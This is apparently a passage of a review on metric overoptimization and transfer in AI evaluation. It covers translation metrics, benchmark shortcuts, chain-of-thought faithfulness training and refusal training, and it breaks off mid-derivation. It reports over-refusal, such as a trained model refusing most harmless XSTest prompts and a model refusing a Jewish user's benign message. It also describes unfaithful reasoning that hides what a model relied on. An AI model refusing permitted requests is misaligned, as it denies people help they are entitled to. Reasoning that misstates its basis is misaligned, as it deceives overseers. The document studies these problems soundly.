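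Kovacs and colleagues selected translations with each of 14 metrics, scored the results on all 14, and averaged the scores over 14 language pairs. As expected, selecting with a metric improved the score on that metric, but much of the gain also appeared on related metrics. MetricX-QE estimates errors, so lower is better, and selecting with it reduced its own score from 1.16 to 0.35. The score on MetricX, a related metric, improved from 1.58 to 0.90. XCOMET-XXL, a neural metric from another family, rose from 82.3 to 84.4, but BLEU fell from 26.4 to 17.6.

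Human raters then marked the errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs and judged the MetricX-QE translations worse than the greedy ones. No single target metric reliably beat greedy decoding. Four did significantly worse than greedy decoding in one language pair each, even though other neural metrics had scored those translations as significantly better. In one example, a Chinese seller says an item has not shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a fluent translation in which the item is out of stock, and both scored it above the accurate greedy version.

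The shared errors described earlier would exaggerate a true gain but not turn it into a loss. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the loss occurs because MBR decoding favours fluent mistakes that many candidates share, since a metric that compares candidates only with each other does not check them against the source.

The drop of almost nine BLEU points does not measure the damage either, because the raters also preferred the greedy translations to the human references. BLEU counts words shared with the reference, so when the reference is weak, it can penalize a better translation for using different words.

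Selecting translations with a mixture of metrics gave the best results. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates on each of several metrics and picked the one with the best average rank. Raters found the translations picked by one such mixture significantly better than greedy ones. A mistranslation that scores well because of one metric's weakness usually ranks lower on the others. The study used one translation model and only one rater per translation. Earlier human evaluations had found that selecting with a single metric did help, but Kovacs and colleagues suspect those gains were mostly in fluency, where newer models have little room to improve.

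In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term metric interference for using the same metric, or related ones, to both build and evaluate a system. They compared a mild form with a strong one. In the mild form, they used a metric to select 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million. For English-to-Chinese, a small model trained on examples selected with the metric CometKiwi beat one trained on random examples on all nine metrics, and BLEU rose from 21.7 to 26.2. Still, each of the three metrics used for selection gave its highest score to the model trained on the data it was used to select, which makes it hard to tell which metric selected the best data.

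In the strong form, the metric was used to choose among finished translations. Choosing from 20 candidates with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered BLEU from 44.5 to 40.2. Pombal and colleagues also looked at individual sentences. When they compared a large and a small version of the same translation model, neither of which used a metric, COMET and chrF, a metric that counts shared character sequences, agreed on the direction of the change for more than 70% of sentences. When they used COMET to choose the translations, agreement fell to about 63%, and sentences whose chrF score did not change gained almost 2 COMET points on average. Normally, people prefer a system with a lead that large about 95% of the time. Choosing translations with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, though less strongly.

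This affected the 2024 WMT shared task, an annual contest for translation systems. A system that used COMET to choose its output came first in all 11 language pairs in the automatic ranking, but not in the human ranking.

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction that needs no new human ratings. They train a model on translations that no metric has influenced, so that it learns to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics. For a system that has used COMET, they replace the real COMET score with this prediction, which removes the part of the gain that the other metrics do not predict.

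The correction helped very little in Pombal and colleagues' main test, which measured agreement with human rankings of pairs of systems on a scale where 1 is perfect. Raw and corrected COMET both scored 0.828. Among the strongest systems, the correction raised agreement from 0.678 to 0.685. One variant reached 0.866 over all the systems, but they picked it by comparing many variants on the same data, which favours variants that score well by chance. The correction also leaves in place any bias that the other metrics share with COMET.

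### Training on a benchmark without its images

The translation studies needed human raters or a metric with different flaws to expose a shortcut. Another approach is to withhold information that the task is supposed to require. If a model can still learn to score well, it must be using something else.

A partial-input baseline is a model that is given only part of the input. One early use was in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. Classifiers given only the second sentence did much better than always guessing the most common answer. Designers of visual benchmarks run a similar "blind" test, in which a model answers questions about an image without being given the image.

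A blind test shows only what a model can answer without further training. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 suggests that designers imagine training a model on similar questions until it scores 90%, and then ask what it still could not do. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turned much the same idea into an experiment.

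They split a benchmark's questions at random into five parts. They trained Qwen2-7B, a language model that cannot see images, on the questions and answers in four parts and scored it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been the test set. They then subtracted the same model's score without this training. The difference is an own gain, and none of it can come from better vision, the construct the benchmark is meant to measure.

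Their revised paper gives these results, in points out of 100. The gains come from unrounded scores.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial questions about videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting, position and depth in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| VideoMME (general questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (expert-level questions in many subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |
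| MMStar (questions selected to need the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use questions built from templates, and the answers follow patterns. The answer to more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while bookcases are never the closer object in the 42 that mention them.

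Training on some of MMMU's questions barely improved scores on the rest, yet OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. It was probably relying on general knowledge, which this kind of training does little to improve. A benchmark can therefore pass this test and still be a poor measure of vision.

MMStar served as a control. Before training, the text-only model did about as badly on MMStar as on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, scoring 24.2 and 25.5 points. Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions, a difference that a blind test without training would have missed. Brown and colleagues also checked whether the model was exploiting several questions about the same room. Keeping all the questions about a room in the same part of the data split reduced the VSI-Bench gain only from 17.9 to 17.0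 points.

The CV-Bench figure is less certain. Repeated runs gave gains of about 13 to 18 points, and part of the gain could come from learning the answer format. The untrained model often began its answer with a word instead of an option letter, and Brown and colleagues gave those answers the credit of a random guess. Marking them wrong would have raised the gain to 18.4 points.

A model can pick up these patterns without seeing the test questions. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates, using other rooms, and trained a video model on them. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. In ordinary held-out testing, the whole 20.4-point gain would have looked like progress in spatial understanding.

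To repair VSI-Bench, they wrote filters that removed 2,768 of its 5,130 questions because their answers were predictable. The trained video model's score without video fell from 44.7 to 32.0 and its score with video from 57.1 to 48.7, so the advantage of seeing the video grew from 12.4 points to 16.7. As a control, they removed the same number of questions at random, and the advantage stayed at 12.4 points. An automated procedure that repeatedly removed the most predictable questions within each question type raised the advantage to between 14.1 and 14.7 points.

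The repair substantially increased the advantage for only two of seven models, the two with the highest initial blind scores. The filters also changed the benchmark's mix of questions, removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues did not repeat the training test on the remaining questions, so new patterns could have appeared among them. On MMMU, where there was little to remove, pruning had no more effect than random deletion.

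### Image size in a safety benchmark

A text-only model cannot detect a shortcut in the images. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) found one while auditing six benchmarks of situational safety, which test whether a model notices that an otherwise harmless request is dangerous in a particular scene. For example, a request for camera settings to photograph moving trains is paired with either a view from above a rail yard or a view from the track.

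In the chat part of MSSBench, each request comes with one safe and one unsafe photograph, so the two can't be told apart from the text. But a rule that calls an image unsafe if its longest side exceeds 640 pixels labels 82.3% of the 1,200 cases correctly. The safe photographs came from COCO, a standard research collection, while the unsafe ones came from the web, where images were often larger. To check that they had not simply tuned the threshold to the data, Barrios and Barrios chose the best threshold on a random half of the groups of cases and tested it on the other half, 200 times. The best threshold was 640 pixels 197 times, and average accuracy on the other half was again 82.3%.

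Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly beat the size rule, with 88.4%. The others ranged from 81.8% for Muse Spark 1.3 to 65.8% for GPT-6 Luna. The size rule gets a competitive score without any understanding of danger, as does the model that answers "unsafe" every time on R-Judge.

A benchmark can contain a shortcut that models don't use. Barrios and Barrios padded every image to the same square size and rescored four small open models. They measured the probability that a model gives a random unsafe case a higher risk score than a random safe one, where 0.5 is chance. For the two best models, this probability fell only from 0.859 to 0.846 and from 0.860 to 0.853. Five of the commercial models also showed no clear loss of accuracy on the cases where the size rule fails. These models' scores therefore probably do not depend on image size, but nobody had trained the models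 on MSSBench. Training on it would reward any behaviour that tracks the label, including responding to image size.

Barrios and Barrios also released a corrected set of 88 pairs whose images are similar in size. The size rule is right on exactly half of these pairs, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0%. The set is small, and other properties of the image files still predict the label slightly better than chance.

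The other benchmarks had no comparable leak through image size, but some had a different problem. In HoliSafe, the safe and unsafe cases of a pair share an image and differ in the request. One model still reached 0.914 on the same probability measure when the image was removed, and seven of the 14 open models did better without the image than with it. A high HoliSafe score is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognize danger in a picture. The labels are not wrong, because a request that names the danger is a legitimate part of the task. VSCBench, which uses the same request for safe and unsafe scenes, had neither problem.

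Even with the image-size shortcut controlled for, a model can do well on the labels without giving safer answers. Barrios and Barrios took 150 pairs from MSSBench, 88 of them from the corrected set, and gave two small models the users' requests without asking them to judge safety. When asked for a label, both models had rated the unsafe scene as riskier in at least 92% of these pairs. In their ordinary answers, one model warned of a risk in 55% of the unsafe scenes and 45% of the safe ones. The other warned in about a quarter of each. When a user standing on the track asked about the moving trains, both models explained shutter speeds.

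## Training on each measure of reasoning faithfulness in turn

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Safety researchers want to read this text for signs that a model relied on something it shouldn't have or intends something harmful. That works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects how the model reached its answer. A model might choose option C because the prompt hints at it, but write an argument for C that never mentions the hint. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that unfaithful explanations can give users unjustified confidence in a model and hide its failures.

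Researchers have begun to train models on measures of faithfulness. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, proposes training on a test that changes the factors a model called decisive and checks whether its answer changes accordingly. It therefore matters what such measures reward. To find out, Sun and colleagues trained models on five faithfulness metrics, one at a time, and scored each trained model on all five and on a sixth.

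### The six metrics

One of their test questions asks for a good strategy to improve health. The options are a high-risk lifestyle, restaurant food, a business trip and (D) a spa trip, and the model also receives the fact that rest is good for health. Suppose it reasons: "Rest is good for health. A spa trip is restful. So the answer is D." Four of the metrics measure how altering this reasoning affects the answer.

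| Metric | Change to the reasoning | Example | If the reasoning is faithful, D should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut off a third of it | "Rest is good for health. A spa trip is restful." | become less likely |
| Adding a mistake | Replace a word with its opposite and let the model continue | "Rest is bad for health…" | become less likely |
| Filler tokens | Replace all of it with dots | "………" | become less likely |
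| Paraphrasing | Reword the opening and let the model continue | "Relaxing does people good…" | stay equally likely |

The score for each of the first three measures is the probability of the original answer before the change minus its probability afterwards. If cutting the reasoning short lowers the probability of answer D from 0.9 to 0.6, the early-answering score is 0.3. Paraphrasing uses the same two probabilities, but its ideal score is zero.

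The fifth metric, CC-SHAP, leaves the text unchanged. It estimates how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and how much it contributed to the reasoning, then takes the cosine similarity of the two sets of contributions. If only two words matter, and their contributions are (0.9, 0.1) for the answer and (0.1, 0.9) for the reasoning, the similarity is 0.18/0.82, or about 0.22. If the two sets match, the similarity is 1.

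Sun and colleagues call these five metrics contextual because they work with the text the model reads and writes. The sixth is parametric because it changes the model's weights. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues introduced this approach in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025). They train a copy of the model to forget the content of one reasoning step, such as "Rest is good for health", and check whether its answer changes. Their original yes-or-no score records whether forgetting any step changes the answer. Sun and colleagues instead use the fraction of steps that change the answer when forgotten. If one step in four does, the unlearning score is 0.25.

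They left out the popular test that plants a hint and checks whether the reasoning mentions it, because its results depend on what researchers count as a mention. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

### From sampled reasoning to training data

The experiment used three open models, Gemma3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and LogiQA (logical reasoning). For each model, dataset and target metric, Sun and colleagues sampled 40 chains of thought per question, at a high temperature to make them vary, and scored them on the target metric. They then trained one copy of the model with SFT on the highest-scoring samples and another with DPO on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring samples.

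The metrics require very different amounts of compute. On one high-end GPU, early answering takes 0.04 seconds per question, paraphrasing 5 seconds, CC-SHAP 5 minutes and unlearning 20 minutes. Sun and colleagues say they didn't train on CC-SHAP because of the compute it requires, but they did train on unlearning, which takes four times as long.

Five target metrics, three models, two datasets and two training methods make 60 trained models. DPO raised the target metric in 29 of 30 cases and SFT in 26 of 30. The SFT failures include two of the three LogiQA models trained on the adding-a-mistake metric, whose scores on it fell by 9.9 and 5.6 points (a point is a hundredth on a metric's scale). With DPO, training on this metric raised it by 14 to 18 points on LogiQA, the largest gains on a target metric in the study.

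### The transfer matrix

Training on a contextual metric raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. Training on unlearning raised contextual scores in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. Transfer was less common among the four contextual metrics that served as targets, occurring in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. If rises and falls were equally likely, we would expect 36 rises in 72 cases.

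The table gives the average changes on OpenBookQA in points, over three models and two training methods.

| Target metric | Early answering | Adding a mistake | Filler tokens | Paraphrasing | CC-SHAP | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | +2.9 | −0.4 | +1.9 | −0.2 | +2.8 | +3.2 |
| Adding a mistake | +2.3 | +3.6 | +1.3 | −1.9 | +2.7 | +1.0 |
| Filler tokens | +3.0 | +1.1 | +1.8 | −0.2 | +1.2 | +4.0 |
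| Paraphrasing | +2.3 | −0.5 | +2.0 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +2.1 |
| Unlearning | +2.2 | +0.3 | +2.0 | −1.9 | +2.0 | +4.8 |

The effects are small, and two of the scores hardly depend on which measure was the training target. The early-answering score rose by 2.2 to 3.0 points whatever the model was trained on, and the filler-token score by 1.3 to 2.0. The filler-token score even rose slightly more after training on early answering, paraphrasing or unlearning than after training on filler tokens. If each target taught something specific, each score should rise clearly more when it is the target, as happens for adding a mistake and unlearning. Nearly equal gains look more like a general effect of training on sampled answers to these questions. Training a copy on randomly chosen samples would show how large that effect is, but Sun and colleagues compare their trained models only with the starting models.

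On LogiQA, the choice of training target mattered more. The early answering score rose by 2.4 points when it was the target and by 0.7 to 1.8 points when it wasn't.

Early answering and filler tokens are also nearly the same metric. Both delete the end of the reasoning, where the model usually states its answer. The starting models' LogiQA scores on the two metrics are almost the same (0.707 and 0.705 for Llama, for example). When one training run lowered Llama's early-answering score by 4.35 points, its filler-token score fell by 4.36. Each of the two improved in 28 of 36 cases after training on another contextual metric, compared with 21 for adding a mistake and 19 for paraphrasing. Much of the reliable transfer within the contextual family is therefore transfer to two metrics that measure nearly the same thing.

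The ranking of targets also varies by dataset. Training on the adding-a-mistake metric raised the other three metrics least often of any target on OpenBookQA (7 of 18 cases) and most often on LogiQA (14 of 18). Sun and colleagues suggest that on OpenBookQA, models can recall the facts and ignore the corrupted step.

The direction of transfer could depend on the training method. On LogiQA, training on paraphrasing with DPO raised the adding-a-mistake scores of all three models, while training on it with SFT lowered them.

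Sun and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for Llama on OpenBookQA and Gemma on LogiQA by resampling the test questions 1,000 times. In each case, 43 of the 50 intervals excluded zero, counting both increases and decreases. Some of the others are wide. For example, after training on unlearning, Llama's adding-a-mistake score changed by −0.1 points, with an interval from −9.5 to +2.9. The intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for differences between training runs with the same settings, which is a serious gap because most effects are two or three points.

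### Is unlearning the better target?

Sun and colleagues conclude that contextual and parametric faithfulness are "positively coupled, yet asymmetric", and they recommend unlearning as the more reliable target. The success rates support this only weakly, since contextual training raised the unlearning score in 83% of cases and unlearning training raised contextual scores in 85% (47 of 55).

The 85% also excludes one of the 12 models trained on unlearning, the Llama model trained with SFT on LogiQA. Sun and colleagues left it out because it did exceptionally badly on the contextual metrics, so they excluded it based on the same outcome they were counting. Including it lowers the figure to 80% (48 of 60). The 83% still includes the four corresponding Llama models trained on contextual metrics, all of which had higher unlearning scores.

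The two counts also differ because only the second includes CC-SHAP, which nobody trained on. Using the same four contextual metrics and every model in both directions turns unlearning's small advantage into a small disadvantage. Contextual training then raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases, and unlearning training raised contextual scores in 36 of 48.

Neither difference means much, because the 55 cases aren't independent. They come from only 11 trained models, each scored on five metrics, so a single bad run can remove several successes.

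The claim of asymmetry therefore has to depend on the sizes of the gains. On OpenBookQA, training on filler tokens raised the unlearning score 83% as much as training on unlearning directly did, while training on adding a mistake raised it only 21% as much. Sun and colleagues contrast this variation with the steady transfer from unlearning to early answering and filler tokens, which rose in all 11 models they counted. But training on unlearning barely improved the score for adding a mistake on OpenBookQA, and it lowered the paraphrasing score by 1.9 points. Across the four contextual metrics, the average transfer from unlearning ranged from −1.9 to +2.2 points, and the average transfer to unlearning ranged from +1.0 to +4.0.

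Individual runs do give the claim some support. Over the 48 cases in each direction, transfer from the contextual scores to the unlearning score averaged 2.2 points, with a standard deviation of 3.7, while transfer from unlearning to the contextual scores averaged 0.8 points, with a standard deviation of 2.7. However, the unlearning score is a fraction of steps and the contextual scores are changes in probability, and this difference in scale can make transfer look asymmetric.

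To explain the asymmetry, Sun and colleagues looked at the training data. About 95% of the samples selected with the unlearning metric were also contextually faithful, while only 15% to 25% of those selected with a contextual metric were also selected with the unlearning metric. The first percentage is the share of samples that do acceptably well on another metric, while the second is the share of questions for which two metrics select exactly the same sample out of 40. Because each metric selects one sample per question, the second percentage would be the same in either direction and cannot explain an asymmetry. It is still good evidence that the metrics have something in common, because two unrelated metrics would select the same sample only 2.5% of the time.

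Unlearning also has a possible shortcut. A model whose answers change after any disturbance to its weights would score well, whether or not it used its stated reasoning. Researchers check for this with two control measures, which *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* defines as follows. Efficacy is the relative fall in the probability of the forgotten step:

efficacy = (probability before − probability after) / probability before

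If the probability of a step falls from 0.5 to 0.1, efficacy is 0.8. Specificity is the share of other questions that the model still answers the same way. Tutek and colleagues found good efficacy in the models they tested, with specificity and general ability largely unchanged. But Sun cites later work in which unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text also changed the scores substantially. Training on the metric could make this worse by favouring fragile answers, so the controls need repeating on every trained model.

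### Paraphrasing against adding a mistake

The paraphrasing score fell in 8 of 12 cases after training on the adding-a-mistake metric, while the adding-a-mistake score rose in 7 of 12 after training on paraphrasing. Sun and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing rewards invariance, because the answer should stay the same after a harmless rewording, while the other three text-tampering metrics reward sensitivity, because the answer should change when the reasoning is damaged. In their view, invariance may support sensitivity, but training for sensitivity can harm invariance.

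General sensitivity to written reasoning doesn't seem to explain why training on adding a mistake can lower paraphrasing scores. A model that pays closer attention to its reasoning might also react more to its exact wording, but then training on early answering or filler tokens should lower paraphrasing scores too. Training on those two targets raised them in 15 of 24 cases. The conflict is also largely confined to one dataset. All six OpenBookQA models trained on adding a mistake scored lower on paraphrasing, but only two of the six LogiQA models did, and one of those fell by 0.4 points with an interval from −2.6 to +3.5.

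A narrower explanation fits these results better. Adding a mistake and paraphrasing are the only two metrics that alter the reasoning and then let the model continue it. Training on adding a mistake favours reasoning in which changing one word leads the continuation towards a different answer. A paraphrase could easily change the answer of a model trained this way as well. This doesn't explain everything, because training on unlearning lowered the paraphrasing score on OpenBookQA by just as much.

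Sun and colleagues checked whether the helper model that wrote the paraphrases was at fault. They read ten cases where the score had fallen and found that the paraphrases generally kept the original meaning. The example they print shows a fall of only 0.12 points, so it is weak evidence about what caused the larger falls.

The paper's scoring of paraphrasing is also somewhat unclear. The paper gives the same formula as for the other metrics, the answer's probability before the change minus its probability after. Training on the highest score would then favour reasoning whose answer becomes less likely after a paraphrase, which is the opposite of invariance.

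The printed formula for the paraphrasing score appears to have the wrong sign. Llama starts with an average paraphrasing score of −0.157 on LogiQA. Under the printed formula, this means that paraphrasing raised the average probability of its original answer by 0.157, so the probability before paraphrasing was at most 0.843. Given Llama's early-answering score of 0.707, cutting the reasoning short would then have lowered that probability to at most 0.136, well below the 0.25 expected from a random guess among four options. If the paraphrasing score is instead the probability after paraphrasing minus the probability before, the original probability can be close to 1, and the probability after truncation would be near chance.

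Even with this correction, training and evaluation use slightly different rules. The training data contain the sample with the highest score, while the ideal score is the one closest to zero. This makes little difference when the model is confident about a question, because a paraphrase can't raise the probability much further. When the model is unsure, the highest score goes to reasoning whose paraphrase raises the probability. The counts of improvements in the evaluation are still valid, because every starting average is below zero and every rise moved it closer to zero.

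### Merging trained models

No single contextual metric reliably improved the others, so Sun and colleagues tried combining models trained on different ones. For each trained model they took the change in its weights, τ = trained weights − starting weights, and added two of these changes to the starting model:

merged weights = starting weights + λ(w₁τ₁ + w₂τ₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ set the balance between the two models, and λ scales the total change. The table shows some of the results for Llama on OpenBookQA, with scores multiplied by 100. All the trained models used DPO.

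| Model | Early answering | Adding a mistake | Filler tokens | Paraphrasing (ideal: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.1 | 9.7 | 15.5 | −2.2 |
| Trained on early answering | 14.8 | 12.2 | 15.4 | −0.4 |
| Trained on adding a mistake | 11.9 | 19.1 | 16.3 | −3.8 |
| Trained on filler tokens | 16.7 | 13.8 | 17.9 | −1.1 |
| Trained on paraphrasing | 15.0 | 9.7 | 17.5 | −1.2 |
| Early answering + filler tokens | 37.6 | 22.6 | 38.0 | −4.0 |
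| Early answering + adding a mistake | 30.7 | 33.1 | 30.8 | −2.5 |

For early answering and paraphrasing, training on the metric itself was not the best way to raise it. Among the single-target models, the one trained on filler tokens scored best on early answering, and the one trained on early answering scored best on paraphrasing.

Merging gave far larger gains. Training on early answering raised the early answering score by 2.7 points and training on filler tokens raised it by 4.7, while merging the two trained models raised it by 25.5. Sun and colleagues attribute such gains to synergy between the objectives. They may also come from the larger total weight change, since the two models' weight changes point in broadly similar directions and adding them moves the model further the same way. Scaling up one model's weight change by a similar amount would show whether the second model contributes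 anything more, but the comparison doesn't include a model scaled this way.

The gains were also less reliable for the other models. In Gemma, merging the model trained on the filler tokens measure with the one trained on the adding a mistake measure lowered the early answering score from its starting value of 9.7 to 8.4.

For all three models, each of the six merged combinations scored worse on paraphrasing (further from zero) than the starting model, even when one of the two models merged had been trained on paraphrasing. Sun and colleagues found that the weight change from paraphrasing training points almost opposite to the others along the main direction in which the changes differ, and they suggest that adding it works more like subtraction. The merging results are stronger evidence of a conflict between invariance and sensitivity than the counts of rises and falls, because the merged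 models became much more sensitive and all of them lost invariance.

The paraphrasing figures need some caution because the main results and the merging table disagree. Llama's starting score is −1.4 in the main results and −2.2 in the merging table. The reported changes match −2.2, so −1.4 is probably a misprint. Gemma's discrepancy is more troubling because, after DPO training on paraphrasing, its score improved by about 1 point in the main results but worsened by about 2 in the merging table.

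### Better answers and more consistent reasoning

Accuracy rose in all 30 OpenBookQA configurations, by an average of 7.8 percentage points with SFT and 6.3 with DPO. The largest increase was for Qwen, from 79.2% to 99.0% after DPO training on early answering. Sun and colleagues present this as reassurance that faithfulness training doesn't harm performance, but it also complicates the faithfulness results. The early-answering score subtracts the model's confidence with truncated reasoning from its confidence with full reasoning. If training raises confidence with full reasoning, the score can rise even though the truncated reasoning is no less useful than before. Accuracy gains this large make controls for general capability necessary.

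Better accuracy can't fully explain the improvement in faithfulness scores. On LogiQA, most of these scores improved even though accuracy rose in only 17 of 30 configurations, with average gains below a tenth of a percentage point. Longer reasoning can't explain the improvement across all targets either. Qwen's LogiQA reasoning averaged 284 tokens before training. After training, it averaged between 271 and 289 tokens for every target except filler tokens, where it rose to 324.

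To see how DPO had changed the text, Sun and colleagues read the Qwen samples from OpenBookQA with the 20 largest score increases on each of four contextual metrics, 27 different samples in all. Fifteen appeared on the lists for two or more metrics, and in these the reasoning usually agreed better with the answer after training. In one, the model had originally written that petrol for motors "does not specifically relate to decaying vegetation" but still chose the option about motors. After training, it explained that petrol comes from fossil fuels, which form from decaying vegetation, and the sample's early-answering score rose from −0.14 to 0.99.

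Reasoning and an answer can agree and both be wrong. On another question, about which wheel would stop a car quicker, the model's reasoning before training favored dry brake pads, but its answer was "wet brake pads". After training, the answer was the same, but the reasoning now supported it by stating that water increases friction by acting as a bonding agent. The early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. The higher score may be fair as a measure of faithfulness alone, since a model's stated reasoning can be bad and still be the reasoning it used. But the model may instead have learned to write a better justification for the same wrong answer.

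Twelve of the 27 cases appeared on only one list, eight of them on the list for adding a mistake. Sun and colleagues attribute most gains of this kind to less post-hoc rationalization, where a model picks an answer first and then justifies it. In some cases, though, the reasoning text hardly changed. On a question about plant growth, the reasoning after training covers the same four options as before and reaches the same verdict on each, in slightly fewer words, yet the score for adding a mistake rose from 0.01 to 0.99. This metric depends on which single word the helper model replaces, so it can probably swing this far by chance, and selecting the largest increases tends to pick out such swings.

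The text changed even less in the cases where the unlearning score rose most. In one case the score rose by 0.77 although the reasoning was almost unchanged. Each contextual list included only one to three of the top 20 unlearning cases. Sun and colleagues take this to suggest that the two kinds of metric measure different aspects of the reasoning. That is hard to reconcile with recommending one of them as a way to improve both.

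No gold score for faithfulness exists to settle such questions, and Sun says the study diagnoses relationships between metrics but doesn't validate any of them. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) shows why validation matters. It tests several new faithfulness metrics on two models, using separate labels of what their reasoning mentioned to establish which model was more faithful. The models' scores differed by a statistically significant amount on every metric, but one metric ranked the less faithful model higher.

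## Lowering one harm score: bias, toxicity and refusal

Researchers often train a model to lower a single harm score, such as the share of its replies that a classifier labels toxic. If they also measure another metric before and after training, they have one row of a transfer matrix. Some effects in these rows are far larger than the two or three points typical of the faithfulness experiments.

### Debiased word embeddings and detoxified models

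An early example involves word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar lists. Embeddings pick up gender stereotypes from the text they learn from. A typical method for removing these stereotypes made words such as "nurse" equally close to "he" and "she". *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two debiasing methods. Both substantially reduced bias by the definition they were built around, but Gonen and Goldberg could still recover gender from the distances between the supposedly neutral words. For example, "nurse" might be equally far from "he" and "she" but still be close to "receptionist".

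In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found that simple interventions easily lowered a language model's automatic toxicity scores but made the model worse at handling text about marginalized groups and text in their dialects. Human raters also often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained after strong interventions, so lowering the score further would partly have meant removing text that people did not find toxic.

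*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) measures the damage from detoxification using perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. The test set paired harmless tweets in African-American English with equivalents in what the paper calls White-Aligned English. Detoxification widened the perplexity gap between the two, and stronger detoxification widened it further. The gap also grew for harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

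In recent chatbots, the same problem appears as refusals. According to *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen, a benchmark about social groups, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. Both results come from audits of finished models, so they cannot show which part of training caused the refusals.

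### Training a model to refuse political manipulation

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, wanted a model that refuses to write political propaganda but still answers factual questions about politics. They generated about 40,000 requests for political manipulation and instructed Qwen3-8B to refuse them. They then trained the same model to give those refusals without the instruction. After four passes through the data, the results were:

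| Metric | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful political requests (target metric) | 9.47% | 84.75% |
| Gives unsafe answers on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak | 26.26% | 0.14% |
| Refuses harmless XSTest prompts | 2.00% | 74.00% |

The trained model refused 185 of XSTest's 250 harmless but risky-sounding prompts, up from 5 (third row). The three harm benchmarks count a plain refusal as safe, so a reluctance to answer anything alarming could also explain the scores in the second row. This weakens the interpretation, suggested by the first two rows, that training on politics made the model safe on everything from weapons to fraud.

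By a rough calculation, indiscriminate refusal could account for nearly three quarters of the fall in unsafe answers. The model went from answering 98% of the XSTest prompts to answering 26%, so it stopped answering about 73% of those it used to answer. If it had stopped answering harmful requests at the same rate, unsafe answers would have fallen from 26% to about 7%. They fell to 0.14%, so the model does distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones to some extent.

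López-Ávila and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of refusals and helpful answers to harmless requests. To test these models, they wrote pairs of political prompts on the same subject. In one pair, the harmless prompt is a question about the Australian Border Force's role in a refugee policy, and the harmful prompt is a request to argue that the force's conduct was malicious. The table gives results after 12 passes, averaged over two runs.

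| Training data | Refuses harmful political requests | Refuses harmless political partners | Unsafe answers on general benchmarks | Refuses XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 83.6% | 63.6% | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| Refusals + general harmless requests, answered by the model itself | 76.0% | 31.0% | 20.6% | 3.0% |
| Refusals + general harmless requests, with answers from another source + harmless political questions | 74.8% | 1.8% | 19.0% | 9.0% |

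When over-refusal fell, most of the apparent safety transfer disappeared. Unsafe answers rose back to about 20%, not far below the original 26%, while the model still refused three quarters of the harmful political requests. The comparison is slightly uneven because the first model had about 8,000 more refusal examples. The harmless examples may also have undone a real safety gain by teaching the model to comply more readily.

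A model can be safe on general benchmarks with less over-refusal than this. López-Ávila and colleagues cite published results for ThinkSafe, a method that trains the same model on refusals of many kinds of harmful request. The trained model's unsafe rate averages 5.6% across the three benchmarks, and its over-refusal rate on XSTest is 1.2%, although the two studies may have used different subsets of the prompts.

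### Why refusal spreads to harmless requests

A training step on one prompt changes the model's weights, and those weights also produce its replies to every other prompt. Let z(x) be the score the model gives to starting its reply to prompt x with a refusal. A step that raises this score moves the weights by η∇z(x), where η is the step size and ∇z(x) is the gradient, the direction in weight space that raises z(x) fastest. For a small step, the refusal score of another prompt x′ changes by

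change in z(x′) ≈ η ∇z(x′)·∇z(x)

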